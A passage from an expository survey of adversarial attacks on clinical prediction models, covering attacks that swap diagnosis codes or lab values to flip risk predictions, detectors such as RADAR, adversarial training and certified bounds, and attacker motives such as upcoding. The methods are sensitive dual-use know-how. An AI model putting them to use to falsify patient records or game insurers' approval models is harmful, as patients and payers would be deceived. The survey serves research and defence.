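The best combination of codes to switch is hard to find because there are so many combinations. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (2020) used the histories of 7,314 patients, each with up to 200 visits and 4,130 possible diagnosis codes per visit. A 200-visit history allows 826,000 single switches and about 340 billion pairs. The target was an LSTM that predicted heart disease with an AUC of 0.91.

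The paper's attack adapts orthogonal matching pursuit, a method from signal processing that builds a solution one component at a time:

1. Compute the gradient for every code in every visit, given the changes made so far.
2. Shortlist the few codes with the steepest gradients.
3. Try each of them on the model and keep the one that moves the prediction furthest.
4. Repeat until the prediction flips or the limit on changes runs out.

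The paper also derives how far such a greedy search can fall short. Let γ be the lowest ratio, over possible sets of changes, between the sum of their separate effects and their joint effect. A full greedy search, which tries every code at each stage, reaches at least

1 − e^(−γ)

of the largest possible effect for that number of changes. If changes never reinforce one another, γ is at least 1 and the search gets at least 63% of the way. If some pairs are twice as strong together as their separate effects suggest, γ can be 0.5 and the guarantee drops to 39%. The guarantee for the gradient shortlist is weaker still, except in the most regular models.

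In practice the attack did much better than its guarantee. Within a limit of 60 seconds per patient, it flipped 98% of predictions with about two switches. A search that shortlisted codes at random flipped 10% to 25%, so the gradient was very useful for choosing codes. But the full greedy search, which could run for an hour, flipped every prediction with a single switch on average. The gradient shortlist often missed the best code, perhaps partly because it ranks codes by steepness alone and so includes some, like cardiomyopathy in the example, that would move the prediction the wrong way.

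The attack could add any diagnosis to any visit, so its ability to overturn every prediction with one code is less alarming than it sounds. For example, adding heart failure to a healthy person's history should raise the predicted risk of heart disease. The paper leaves the plausibility of changes to later work, so its 98% figure includes an unknown number of cases in which the new prediction was right for the altered record.

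### Attacks without gradients: MedAttacker

*MedAttacker* restricts its changes much more. It replaces at most five codes, each with another from the same clinical category, and has access to 20 of a patient's roughly 40 visits. It uses only the model's output scores. It first measures how much each visit and each code affects the prediction. These measurements set the initial odds of choosing each position, which reinforcement learning then improves by trial and error. At each chosen position, the attack tries up to ten substitutes and keeps the most effective one.

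The data came from insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with between 9,540 and 12,320 patients in each set. Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded on 11.8% of test patients for heart failure, 14.6% for kidney disease and 15.3% for dementia. Random substitutions succeeded on about 1%. These percentages are of all test patients, including those the model had already misclassified, so the share of correct predictions that flipped was somewhat higher.

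Against RETAIN, the researchers compared it with LAVA, which could use gradients.

| Attack on RETAIN | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 12.3% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| MedAttacker | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |

MedAttacker did better on the dementia dataset, which was the smallest. The paper suggests this is because a model trained on fewer patients has less accurate gradients. Another possible explanation is that the gradient only estimates the effect of a swap, whereas MedAttacker tries each swap on the model and observes the result.

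For one heart failure model, raising the limit from five changes to 15 increased the attack's success rate from 23% to 31%. Keeping the limit at five but letting the attack reach 40 visits instead of 20 increased it by about the same amount. This result supports the paper's recommendation to restrict access to records. The paper also recommends transformers, networks that process all visits in parallel, as more robust, but the evidence for that is mixed. The transformer lost less accuracy than RETAIN on two datasets but more on kidney disease (12.9% against 8.8%).

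In one example, three substitutions lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. Low back pain became a neck complaint, chronic airway obstruction became a form of chronic bronchitis, and alcohol abuse became alcohol dependence in remission. None of these changes would look strange in a record, and they should have had little effect on the prediction. The example is therefore better evidence of a fault in the model than adding an unrelated disease would be.

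### What a medical ontology adds

Codes in the same category can still contradict each other. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are close together in the classification, as are open and closed hip fractures, but one usually can't replace the other. *SurvAttack*, which attacks survival models, therefore uses three checks. It takes substitutes and additions from codes that share a parent in a medical ontology, a tree that groups diagnoses or drugs by meaning. It keeps only those that appear in at least 75% of the records that contain the original code. Finally, a separate neural network converts the whole history into a list of numbers before and after the attack, and the cosine similarity of the two lists must be at least 0.90.

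The data covered 77,809 hospital patients, about 16% of whom developed acute kidney injury. The attack altered the records of 3,549 of these patients and lowered the concordance index to almost zero for all four models, so they ranked nearly every comparable pair of patients in the wrong order.

| Model | Original concordance | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.06 |
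| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The attack reached such low values because it used the patients' real outcomes to make those who never developed kidney injury look urgent and those who did look safe. Among only the patients who developed kidney injury, CoxCC's concordance fell much less, from 0.55 to 0.46, and the original ranking was already close to chance. Most of the drop in concordance therefore came from mixing up the two groups, and an attacker who did not know the outcomes could not have chosen the changes so well.

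Taking similarity into account when choosing changes also made the attack slightly stronger, lowering the concordance of CoxCC to 0.08 rather than 0.09. Large early changes to the history use up the similarity limit and stop the attack before it has finished.

The checks make individual codes more believable, but they have gaps. Frequent co-occurrence is a sensible test for an added code, since it favours diagnoses that similar patients often have, but it is a poor test for a replacement, because codes that often appear together are not necessarily interchangeable. The similarity network was trained on a survival task, so it may overlook clinically important differences that do not affect the predicted risk.

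A plausible record can also describe a sicker patient. The most commonly added diagnosis was a heart attack, in 12.4% of cases. *SurvAttack* cites research showing that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold, so a model should respond to the new code. In another case, the attack made 11 changes to a history of 44 codes and the similarity score was still 0.96, so a limit of 0.90 evidently allows changes to a quarter of a record.

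### How far the results can be compared

The studies differ in almost every respect that affects a success rate.

| Attack | Data | Allowed changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 37,559 MIMIC-III series | Any of 912 values, with an ℓ1 penalty | Over half of predicted survivors flipped with 3% of entries changed |
| LAVA | Coded histories | Few codes, chosen by saliency and attention | Precision–recall area from 0.5 to 0.08 |
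| Matching pursuit | 7,314 coded histories | Any code in any visit | 98% flipped with about two changes |
| MedAttacker | Three sets of insurance claims | Up to five swaps within a category | 12% to 15% of test patients |
| SurvAttack | 77,809 hospital histories | Add, delete or swap, with three checks | Concordance from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08 |

The widest gap in success rates is between matching pursuit, which reached 98% with two changes, and MedAttacker, which reached no more than 27% against any model with five changes. Access to gradients can explain only part of this gap, since LAVA also had gradients and succeeded on 11% to 12% of patients in the same comparison. The freedom to insert any diagnosis probably matters more, but no study has tested attacks under both sets of rules on the same model and patients, so the size of that effect is unknown.

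Of the datasets used in these experiments, only MIMIC-III is open to other researchers, which is one reason later work has reused Sun and colleagues' processed data. The claims and hospital histories used in the black-box attacks are private, so outside researchers cannot easily check the results.

Sun and colleagues, *MedAttacker* and *SurvAttack* all argue that their altered records look reasonable, but none reports asking clinicians. They base the argument on the number of changes, on code categories or on another model's similarity score. A simple, direct test would be to mix original and altered records and ask doctors which ones look wrong and whether they would expect a different outcome.

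### Detecting altered records

A hospital could also screen records before they reach the model. Wang and colleagues built RADAR for this purpose. It uses a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses a time series into a short summary and then rebuilds the series from it. Because it trains only on unaltered records, it should rebuild ordinary ones well and altered ones badly. RADAR flags a record if any of three measures is too high:

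- the difference between the original and rebuilt series;
- the difference between the mortality model's predictions for the two;
- the uncertainty of the prediction for the rebuilt series.

The third measure detected the largest number of altered records. An attack usually moves a patient's prediction only just past the decision threshold, so rebuilding the series tends to leave the prediction near 50%.

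On Sun and colleagues' data, RADAR detected more than 90% of altered records at a setting that let 95% of genuine ones pass. But if 10 of every 10,000 records in a hospital were altered, RADAR would catch about nine and also flag about 500 genuine ones, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false.

When RADAR flags a record as attacked, it reverses the model's prediction, which works in a test where nearly every flagged record has been attacked. Wang and colleagues found that this did not reduce accuracy on genuine records, probably because the flagged ones were often borderline cases that the model had got wrong. But reversing a correct prediction of death could silence an alert, a risk that repeating the blood test would avoid.

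Detection was less successful on coded histories. Watson and Al Moubayed looked for LAVA's changes using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. A detector trained on the SHAP values of genuine and altered records was right 77% of the time on MIMIC-III and 81% on the Chinese data. Versions trained only on genuine records reached 65% and 66% on MIMIC-III, and 53% on the Chinese data, which is close to chance. LAVA changes few entries, so there is less for a detector to find.

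Detectors can also fail on attacks they weren't trained on. On chest X-rays, the same kind of detector was 99% to 100% accurate on the attack used in training, but 46% to 58% accurate on a different attack. RADAR avoids this weakness because it isn't trained on attacks.

To test RADAR against an attacker who knows about the detector, Wang and colleagues designed a version of their attack that keeps altered records statistically closer to real ones. For the same size of change, this version succeeded more often than the ordinary attack, and RADAR detected it less often. RADAR also detected larger changes more often than smaller ones, so its detection rate depends on how far past the threshold an attack goes.

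Razmi and colleagues found a larger drop in RADAR's detection rate with a different kind of attack. RADAR detected every conventional adversarial example against their RETAIN mortality model. They then built an attack that distorts the model's explanation, the list of measurements it presents as important, without changing its prediction. They designed the attack to keep both the record and the model's output close to normal, and RADAR detected far fewer of these records. This attack is easier than one that must change the prediction from death to survival, so the result does not show how often RADAR would detect a well-hidden attack on the prediction itself.

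## Training on perturbed patients and computing guaranteed bounds

Instead of screening records for signs of an attack, developers can train the model to resist one. Adversarial training looks for the weights w that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each patient's record:

minimise over w:  (1/N) Σᵢ max L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w),  with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. One round works as follows:

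1. Take a batch of patients.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each record with FGSM or PGD.
3. Hold the altered records fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, using the patients' original outcomes.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack it with the new weights.

The attack has to start from scratch in each round because altered records that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones. With ten-step PGD, a round takes eleven gradient computations instead of one. *DeepTrust* (2025), a malware detector with yes-or-no features, reduces this computation by carrying one perturbation forward and adding to it. Many developers also include the loss on unaltered records so that the model learns from both kinds.

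### What the worst case does to a logistic regression

In logistic regression, the inner maximum has an exact formula. With m for a patient's margin (the logit, with its sign reversed for survivors), the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers every patient's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst loss is

log(1 + e^−(m − ε‖w‖₁))

For the patient in the earlier four-feature example, this formula gives the same loss as the FGSM step did. Developers can minimise this loss directly, without running an attack.

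Suppose a model has three independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 both among patients who died and among survivors. With plenty of data, ordinary logistic regression gives each feature a weight equal to the difference between the two groups' means. The attack moves each group ε towards the other, which narrows every difference by 2ε. Adversarial training therefore reduces each weight by 2ε, or to zero if the weight is smaller than 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the weights are as follows.

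| Feature | Difference between group means | Ordinary weight | Weight after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Creatinine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sodium | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

Like adversarial training, an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss, shrinks weights and removes weak features. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength, λ, regardless of the model's errors, whereas in adversarial training the strength is ε times the average predicted probability of the wrong outcome on the altered records. A patient whom the model still classifies correctly and confidently after the attack adds almost nothing to the pull, while a badly misclassified patient adds nearly the full ε. If the model can separate all deaths from all survivors even under attack, the pull fades and the weights can grow without limit, which an ℓ1 penalty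 would prevent.

Developers usually tune λ so that the model predicts well for new patients, and the best value tends to shrink as the dataset grows. They choose the budget ε to reflect how far a record might change, so it doesn't depend on the dataset's size.

### Transfer between age and sex groups

In *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, Yu, Chen and colleagues asked whether adversarial training helps a model work on a different group of patients. They trained logistic regressions on the 714 MIMIC-III features, with ε = 0.1 and 20 attack steps, which are equivalent to one step in a linear model. They gave the loss on the altered records a weight between 0 and 1 relative to the loss on the originals. They split the patients by sex and at age 60, then tested each model on its own group and the opposite one. They also tested models trained on all patients.

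For predicting death in hospital, adversarial training gave a higher AUROC than ordinary training in every comparison except one, in which the model was trained on all patients and tested on those under 60. When the model was trained on men and tested on women, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.799 to 0.828. Yu and colleagues suggest that the altered records act as extra data, which would help small groups more than the full dataset.

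These gains are probably overestimated. For each comparison, the researchers tried several weightings of the altered records and reported the best result, and they describe only a training set and a test set. The best weighting was 0.3 for men to women but 0.1 for men to men, where larger values steadily lowered the AUROC. A weighting near zero is almost the same as ordinary training, so the best of several would rarely look worse than ordinary training. The women's test set was also small, at 1,439 stays. If 11% of these patients died, as in Sun and colleagues' data, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02. The comparison between two models is somewhat more precise because both were tested on the same patients.

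A second experiment started from the model for one group and retrained it on the other, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength by trying different values. The three tasks were predicting death, length of stay and 25 diagnoses, with four transfers for each. Adversarial training of the original model improved 11 of the 12 results, and using it again during retraining improved nine of them further.

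The improvement may come from shrinking the weights, with no special role for the gradient. Yu and colleagues had removed the ℓ2 penalty from the benchmark's logistic regression, which slightly lowered its performance, so they compared adversarial training with a model that had 714 overlapping features and no penalty on its weights. They describe adversarial training as equivalent to a sparsity penalty and report a cosine similarity of 0.81 between the two sets of weights. The margin formula supports a resemblance but not an equivalence, and a cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees. It would be more useful to test whether a model trained with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty transfers between groups equally well.

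The records were also altered without regard to the rules that link the 714 columns, so many of them were probably impossible. This matters less in training than in an attack, because training on an impossible record can still improve the model's weights. But Yu and colleagues interpret the altered records as patients from a group between the two, which is harder to justify if many of the records are impossible.

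### Bounds from below and from above

No simple formula gives a neural network's highest loss over the permitted changes to a patient's record. An attack gives only a lower bound on that loss, because a better attack might find an altered record with a higher one. Training with FGSM or PGD therefore lowers the loss on the records the attack finds but may miss worse ones. Verification methods instead calculate an upper bound, which the loss on any permitted record cannot exceed.

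The simplest such method is interval propagation, which passes a range through the network instead of a single number. To find the top of the range for a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. To find the bottom, it takes the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight.

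Suppose ε is 0.2 and a small survival network receives standardised lactate and creatinine. Its one hidden layer has two units. One computes lactate minus creatinine, and the other computes lactate plus creatinine minus 1. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The logarithm of the monthly hazard is the sum of the two units' outputs minus 3.

| | Original record | Range from interval propagation |
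|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Creatinine | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Lactate − creatinine | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Lactate + creatinine − 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Log hazard | −2.0 | −2.8 to −1.2 |
| Average survival (months) | 7.4 | 3.3 to 16.4 |

The calculation guarantees that no permitted change can bring the predicted survival below 3.3 months. This bound is loose because it assumes that both units reach 0.9 in the same record, although one does so only if creatinine is 0.3 and the other only if creatinine is 0.7. Creatinine cancels out when the two units are added. The lowest predicted survival for any permitted record is 5.0 months, with lactate at 1.2, and FGSM finds that record.

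CROWN, another verification method, expresses each unit's bounds as linear functions of the inputs, so the two creatinine terms would cancel and the bound would be exact. CROWN takes more computation than interval propagation. CROWN-IBP combines the two methods, and Potter and colleagues used it to train survival models.

### Results on ten survival datasets

Potter and colleagues' method, SAWAR, weights the ordinary loss and the CROWN-IBP upper bound equally. During training, the budget rises gradually to 0.5 standard deviations. The datasets, each with between 146 and 7,874 patients, cover conditions such as heart attack, AIDS and prostate cancer. The researchers compared SAWAR with training on FGSM, PGD or random noise, and with two existing neural survival models that do not perturb the inputs, DRAFT and AAE-Cox.

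The worst-case test replaces each patient's predicted hazard with its CROWN-IBP upper bound. The table gives SAWAR's average change relative to DRAFT. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted survival probability and what happened, averaged over time, so a decrease is an improvement.

| ε in the test | Concordance index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.6% | −0.7% |
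| 0.1 | +1.9% | −10.9% |
| 0.3 | +12.8% | −42.9% |
| 0.5 | +66.2% | −55.3% |
| 0.8 | +92.5% | −48.1% |
| 1.0 | +72.8% | −37.6% |

SAWAR also did best on likelihood, which measures how much probability the model assigned to the observed survival times. Its average rank among the six methods was 1.7 on unaltered records. In the worst-case test, it ranked first on all ten datasets at every budget of 0.2 or more.

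Potter and colleagues summarise the results as an improvement of "up to 150%", which is a relative change from a competing method's score, not a gain of 150 percentage points. The figure can only refer to perturbed data, because SAWAR's largest concordance gain over any other method on unaltered records was 17% across all datasets.

Relative changes become very large when the competing score is close to zero. At ε = 0.8, in a dataset on blood proteins and mortality, concordance was 0.115 for DRAFT and 0.866 for SAWAR, which is 653% higher. That dataset accounts for about 65 of the 92.5 percentage points in the average gain. The median gain at this ε was about 14%, and on the leukaemia data SAWAR did worse than DRAFT (0.524 against 0.596).

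The worst-case test also favours SAWAR because it uses the same kind of bound that SAWAR is trained to tighten. Another network might have a loose bound and score badly even if no permitted record could change its predictions much. The test also raises every patient's hazard, which would improve the prediction for someone who died much sooner than the model expected.

The FGSM test is fairer, although the attack as printed is weaker than true FGSM. SAWAR had the best average concordance rank at budgets up to 0.8, but PGD training ranked better at 0.9 and 1.0. SAWAR did better than the other methods on Brier score and likelihood at every budget. At ε = 0.1, the setting closest to a small clinical change, its average concordance rank was 1.5, compared with 1.9 for AAE-Cox and 5.2 for DRAFT. The evidence that SAWAR helps against FGSM is reasonably good, but the percentages from the worst-case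 test exaggerate the benefit.

### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested this on their loan-default models. They replaced a fifth of the training data with altered records, then tested each model on several attacks, including salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum. Mixed training combined all the attacks. The AUCs for logistic regression are below.

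| Training records | Unaltered test | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| PGD | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.855 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |

Training on either FGSM or PGD examples protected against the other attack, but neither helped with salt-and-pepper noise. This held for both the neural network and the transformer. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend mixed training when the type of attack is unknown.

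The high scores under FGSM and PGD are suspicious because an attack should not make defaults easier to detect. The attacks appear to have altered only loans that ended in default, since the share of repaid loans classified correctly was 0.839 both before and after. The alteration was therefore a sign of default, and Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned to recognise it.

In a logistic regression, a step along the model's own gradient always makes a defaulting loan look safer, so it cannot raise the AUC above its original value. The test loans must have been altered using a different model's gradient, probably that of the model trained on unaltered loans. An attacker who recomputed the gradient for the new model would lower the AUC more, so the AUC of 0.947 does not measure the new model's robustness.

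Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict income from census data, then attacked each model using its own gradients. The attack could change six continuous features. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners classified correctly, was as follows:

| Model | Training | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
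| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Neural network | Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% |

Adversarial training lowered performance on unaltered records by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points and raised it under attack by 8 to 11 points. The training attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, but the models were also robust to perturbations three times as large.

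There is less evidence for clinical models. Eniolade used records perturbed with FGSM to train breast cancer and intensive-care mortality models, and describes them as more resistant to FGSM, the same attack used in training.

### A Parkinson's study that tests something else

Adversarial training can also affect how a model treats different groups. Rivas and Frank found that in an ordinary logistic regression, PGD widened the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income from 19 to 24 percentage points. After adversarial training, the gap stayed near 19 points under attack, but it was still about 18 points on unaltered records.

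In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) study robustness and fairness together in models that detect Parkinson's disease, using data on 1,084 people. One of their attacks poisons the training data by flipping 5% of the labels. The other adds a column that matches the patient's race, age group or sex 90% of the time. Neither attack is an adversarial example, and the researchers list gradient attacks among the threats they did not test.

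They also report a neural network "with adversarial robustness", but it was trained with adversarial debiasing, not to resist altered records. A second network predicts a patient's group from the first network's predictions, and the first is trained to make this difficult. This reduced the racial gap in positive predictions from 9.4 to 3.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 74.9%.

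Muhammad and colleagues' fairness results for the label-flipping attack contradict their conclusions. Disparate impact, the ratio of two groups' positive prediction rates, equals 1 when the rates are equal. For race, they report that this ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.79, which they call less fair even though it is closer to 1. Their table lists the same change as the result of a bias-reduction step, so it is unclear what caused it.

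Other figures cannot all be correct. The study reports an accuracy of about 82% for the decision tree, with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 3%. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it could not exceed 5%. The study therefore provides no usable evidence about gradient-based robustness, and little about how attacks affect fairness.

### Accuracy and calibration on unaltered patients

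Adversarial training can also make predicted risks less extreme than the true risks. In the example with lactate, creatinine and sodium, suppose deaths and survivals are equally common. A patient's lactate is two standard deviations above the midpoint between the groups, and the other two values are at the midpoint. The true risk is 88%, but the adversarially trained model predicts 83% because it was trained on perturbed values and this patient's values are unperturbed. For low-risk patients, it predicts too high a risk.

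If a hospital recalibrated the model on unaltered patients, all the weights would grow by about the same factor. This wouldn't change the AUROC, either with or without an attack, but the larger weights would let an attack change the predicted risk by more. Part of the apparent protection therefore came from the model's underconfident predictions.

Potter and colleagues note a more extreme version of this problem, in which a survival model trained only on the worst-case bound can reduce its loss by relying less on the patient's features, making everyone's predicted survival more alike. They kept the ordinary loss in SAWAR to limit this. As evidence of good calibration, they show that the average predicted survival curve closely follows the observed one. This check does not establish that individual risks are accurate, because a model that gave every patient the same curve could pass it.

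Their comparison also suggests that the training method affects concordance on unaltered records. FGSM and PGD training had average ranks of 4.5 and 4.1, worse than DRAFT's 3.3, while SAWAR ranked best at 2.3. However, SAWAR and DRAFT use different ranking losses, so the difference between them may not be due to adversarial training alone.

### Ordinary noise and new hospitals

Resistance to worst-case steps does not necessarily help with random measurement error. Adversarial training penalizes models that rely on many weak features, but such models can cope well with independent errors because the errors partly cancel. The AUROCs for the three-feature example are as follows.

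| Model | Unaltered | Worst case, ε = 0.1 | Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.762 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.784 | 0.727 | 0.759 |

Adversarial training slightly improves predictions under attack and slightly worsens them under noise, even though the noise is typically much larger than the attack. The calculation assumes unlimited training data and equal noise in every feature. With few patients, smaller weights could also reduce overfitting and so improve predictions on noisy records.

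The credit results also show that protection against gradient attacks need not extend to noise, although salt-and-pepper noise resembles gross data-entry errors more than small laboratory errors. Potter and colleagues trained one model on random noise but did not test any model against it. The noise-trained model had an average concordance rank of 5.2 out of 6 under FGSM with ε = 0.1, so training on noise gave little protection against that attack.

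Applying a model at a new hospital is a different problem. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) used 334,812 intensive-care stays from four sources in Europe and the United States to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. When a model was applied to a source it had not trained on, its AUROC fell by as much as 0.21. Models trained on several sources together usually performed about as well as the best single-source model, but they often overestimated risk.

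They also tested five training methods designed to help models generalise, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. One of them, GroupDRO, resembles adversarial training because it minimises the worst loss, but it takes the worst case across hospitals instead of across altered records. It did significantly better than ordinary training in two of 12 tests and never significantly worse. Another, VREx, raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 at the Swiss source and lowered it at the other three.

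Rockenschaub and colleagues did not test training on perturbed records, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether it helps across hospitals. Yu and colleagues' age and sex groups all came from one hospital, so their gains do not answer that question either. Hospitals differ in which tests doctors order, how they treat patients and how ill those patients are. In the mortality analysis, the share of patients who died ranged from 5.5% to 15.8% across the four sources. A budget of ε = 0.1 covers small shifts in recorded values, which are only a minor part of the differences between hospitals.

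## What a successful perturbation shows about a clinical model

A successful attack shows that a small change to a patient's record can change the model's prediction. It doesn't show whether anyone could or would make that change in a hospital, or whether ordinary errors would have the same effect.

### From a flipped prediction to a harmed patient

An adversarial example can harm a patient only if four things are true:

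1. Someone can find the harmful change, using the model's gradient or a substitute for it.
2. That person can alter the record before the model reads it.
3. The altered record passes any checks along the way.
4. Staff or software act on the wrong prediction, and the patient is worse off as a result.

Most experiments test whether an attacker can find the perturbation and assume that the other conditions for an attack are met. Chang and colleagues describe who might attack a healthcare model, why, and with what access.

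| Possible attacker | Access | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Data they supply themselves, for example in telemedicine | Avoid a stigmatising diagnosis or move up a surgery waiting list |
| Doctor or nurse | Enters data and sees predictions | Bill for unnecessary treatment |
| Insurer | Little direct access | Money that depends on the prediction |
| Criminal | Weaknesses in hospital software | Disrupt services or steal data |
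| Company hosting the model | Possibly the model itself | Usually assumed to be curious about private data |

Most people with a reason to change the model's predictions cannot compute its gradients. They would have to use a surrogate model or work with the company, which could compute the gradients but has little reason to change predictions.

The last condition depends on how the hospital uses the model. A missing alert matters less if nurses are also watching the patient. They need to be, because Sun and colleagues' network missed 19% of deaths even without an attack. Software that approves insurance claims may have nobody checking its decisions.

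### Billing and other incentives

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in 2019 that money makes healthcare a likely place for adversarial attacks. In the United States, billing codes determine what an insurer pays, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to check claims. They put medical fraud at $250 billion. Upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, is a common practice.

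Not all such behaviour is fraud. A medical society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It suggested billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, so every code submitted would still be true. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) gives a related example from US public insurance, which pays more for a patient with diabetes who also has heart failure. Doctors are allowed to record the second diagnosis if it is real, though inventing it is fraud. Someone who knew the payment formula could look for the true codes that would raise the payment most, much as a gradient attack ranks codes by their effect on a prediction.

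Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor who is certain a patient needs an opioid but expects the insurer to refuse it based on a risk model. The doctor could add billing codes or phrases that an algorithm had selected to get the prescription approved. In another scenario, a company running a drug trial perturbs the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures an improvement.

The article acknowledges that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare. The incentives it describes also apply mainly to models that control payments or approvals, whereas most of the experiments on patient records attack models that predict death or disease. It is harder to see who would profit from suppressing a mortality alert. A billing attack usually harms the insurer directly, but it can harm patients too. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*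 (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) cites a Florida dermatologist who went to prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the *Science* article treats doctors as the likely attackers and mostly neglects insurers. Slee compares attacks with workarounds, in which staff alter an input to correct a system's mistake. Welfare caseworkers in Ontario, for example, learned to enter clients' data so that an automated system reached the decisions they thought were right. When nobody knows the correct answer for a case, an attack and a workaround can look the same.

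This matters for the defence Finlayson and colleagues propose, which is to store a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the data at capture. Any later change to the data would produce a different hash. Slee argues that this would block workarounds as well as attacks and leave doctors less room for judgement. Hashing would also protect only part of a patient record. It could expose a laboratory result that someone changed after the analyser reported it, but not a false blood pressure typed in by hand or a selective choice of diagnosis codes, because these have no earlier version to compare.

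### Does someone who can edit a record need a gradient?

A person who can change a lactate value from 4.0 to 3.9 can usually change it to 1.0. They could then silence the alert without knowing anything about the model, so they don't seem to need the gradient.

The 2018 paper argues that crude substitution is easier to catch than an adversarial perturbation. A fraudster could submit a photograph of another patient's cancerous mole, but medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check whether the image belongs to the right patient. An adversarial perturbation leaves the identifying details in place. For billing codes, the equivalent is a combination of individually truthful codes that yields an unusually high payment.

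Finlayson and colleagues also measured how much the optimisation adds. They covered part of each image with a patch made from the image that the model most confidently assigned to the wrong diagnosis, then compared its effect with that of a patch computed from gradients.

| Images | Original accuracy | Ordinary patch | Gradient patch | Gradient patch from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 78.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
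| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reply is weaker for patient records. A lactate result has no fingerprint, although a hospital can compare it with the patient's earlier results. Many small changes would pass that comparison more easily than one large change. A gradient gives the direction of each change, but a doctor often knows the directions already. In the earlier four-feature example, FGSM lowered age, lactate and creatinine and raised blood pressure, as anyone would to make a patient look healthier, so a doctor who guessed those directions would produce the same record.

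Guessing works less well with many features. In the example with 714 features of equal weight, the full sign step cut the predicted risk from 90% to 20%. An attacker who guessed three quarters of the signs correctly would shift the logit only half as far, leaving the risk at 60%. With 90% correct, the risk would be 34%. The gradient is most useful where the model contradicts medical knowledge. For example, raising creatinine, which few doctors would think to try, helped switch the prediction of Sun and colleagues' network from death to survival.

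### Tree ensembles and surrogate models

Many models for tabular data have no useful input gradient. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether lactate is at least 2.0, and gives every patient who reaches the same endpoint the same prediction. Random forests average many trees, while XGBoost adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a gradient boosting method, but the gradient in that name is the slope of the loss with respect to the predictions, and XGBoost uses it only in training.

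Suppose a decision tree predicts a 40% risk of death for a lactate of 2.0 or more and 15% below that. For a patient at 2.1, the input gradient is zero, although lowering lactate by 0.2 would reduce the prediction to 15%. An attacker can get around this with a transfer attack, which starts by training a logistic regression to imitate the tree. This surrogate gives lactate a positive weight, so FGSM on the surrogate lowers lactate to below 2.0, and the tree then predicts 15% for the altered record.

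A surrogate can also give misleading gradients. If the tree assigns a high risk to both low and high sodium, a logistic regression can only model risk as either rising or falling with sodium, so its gradient will be wrong for some patients and may be close to zero for all of them.

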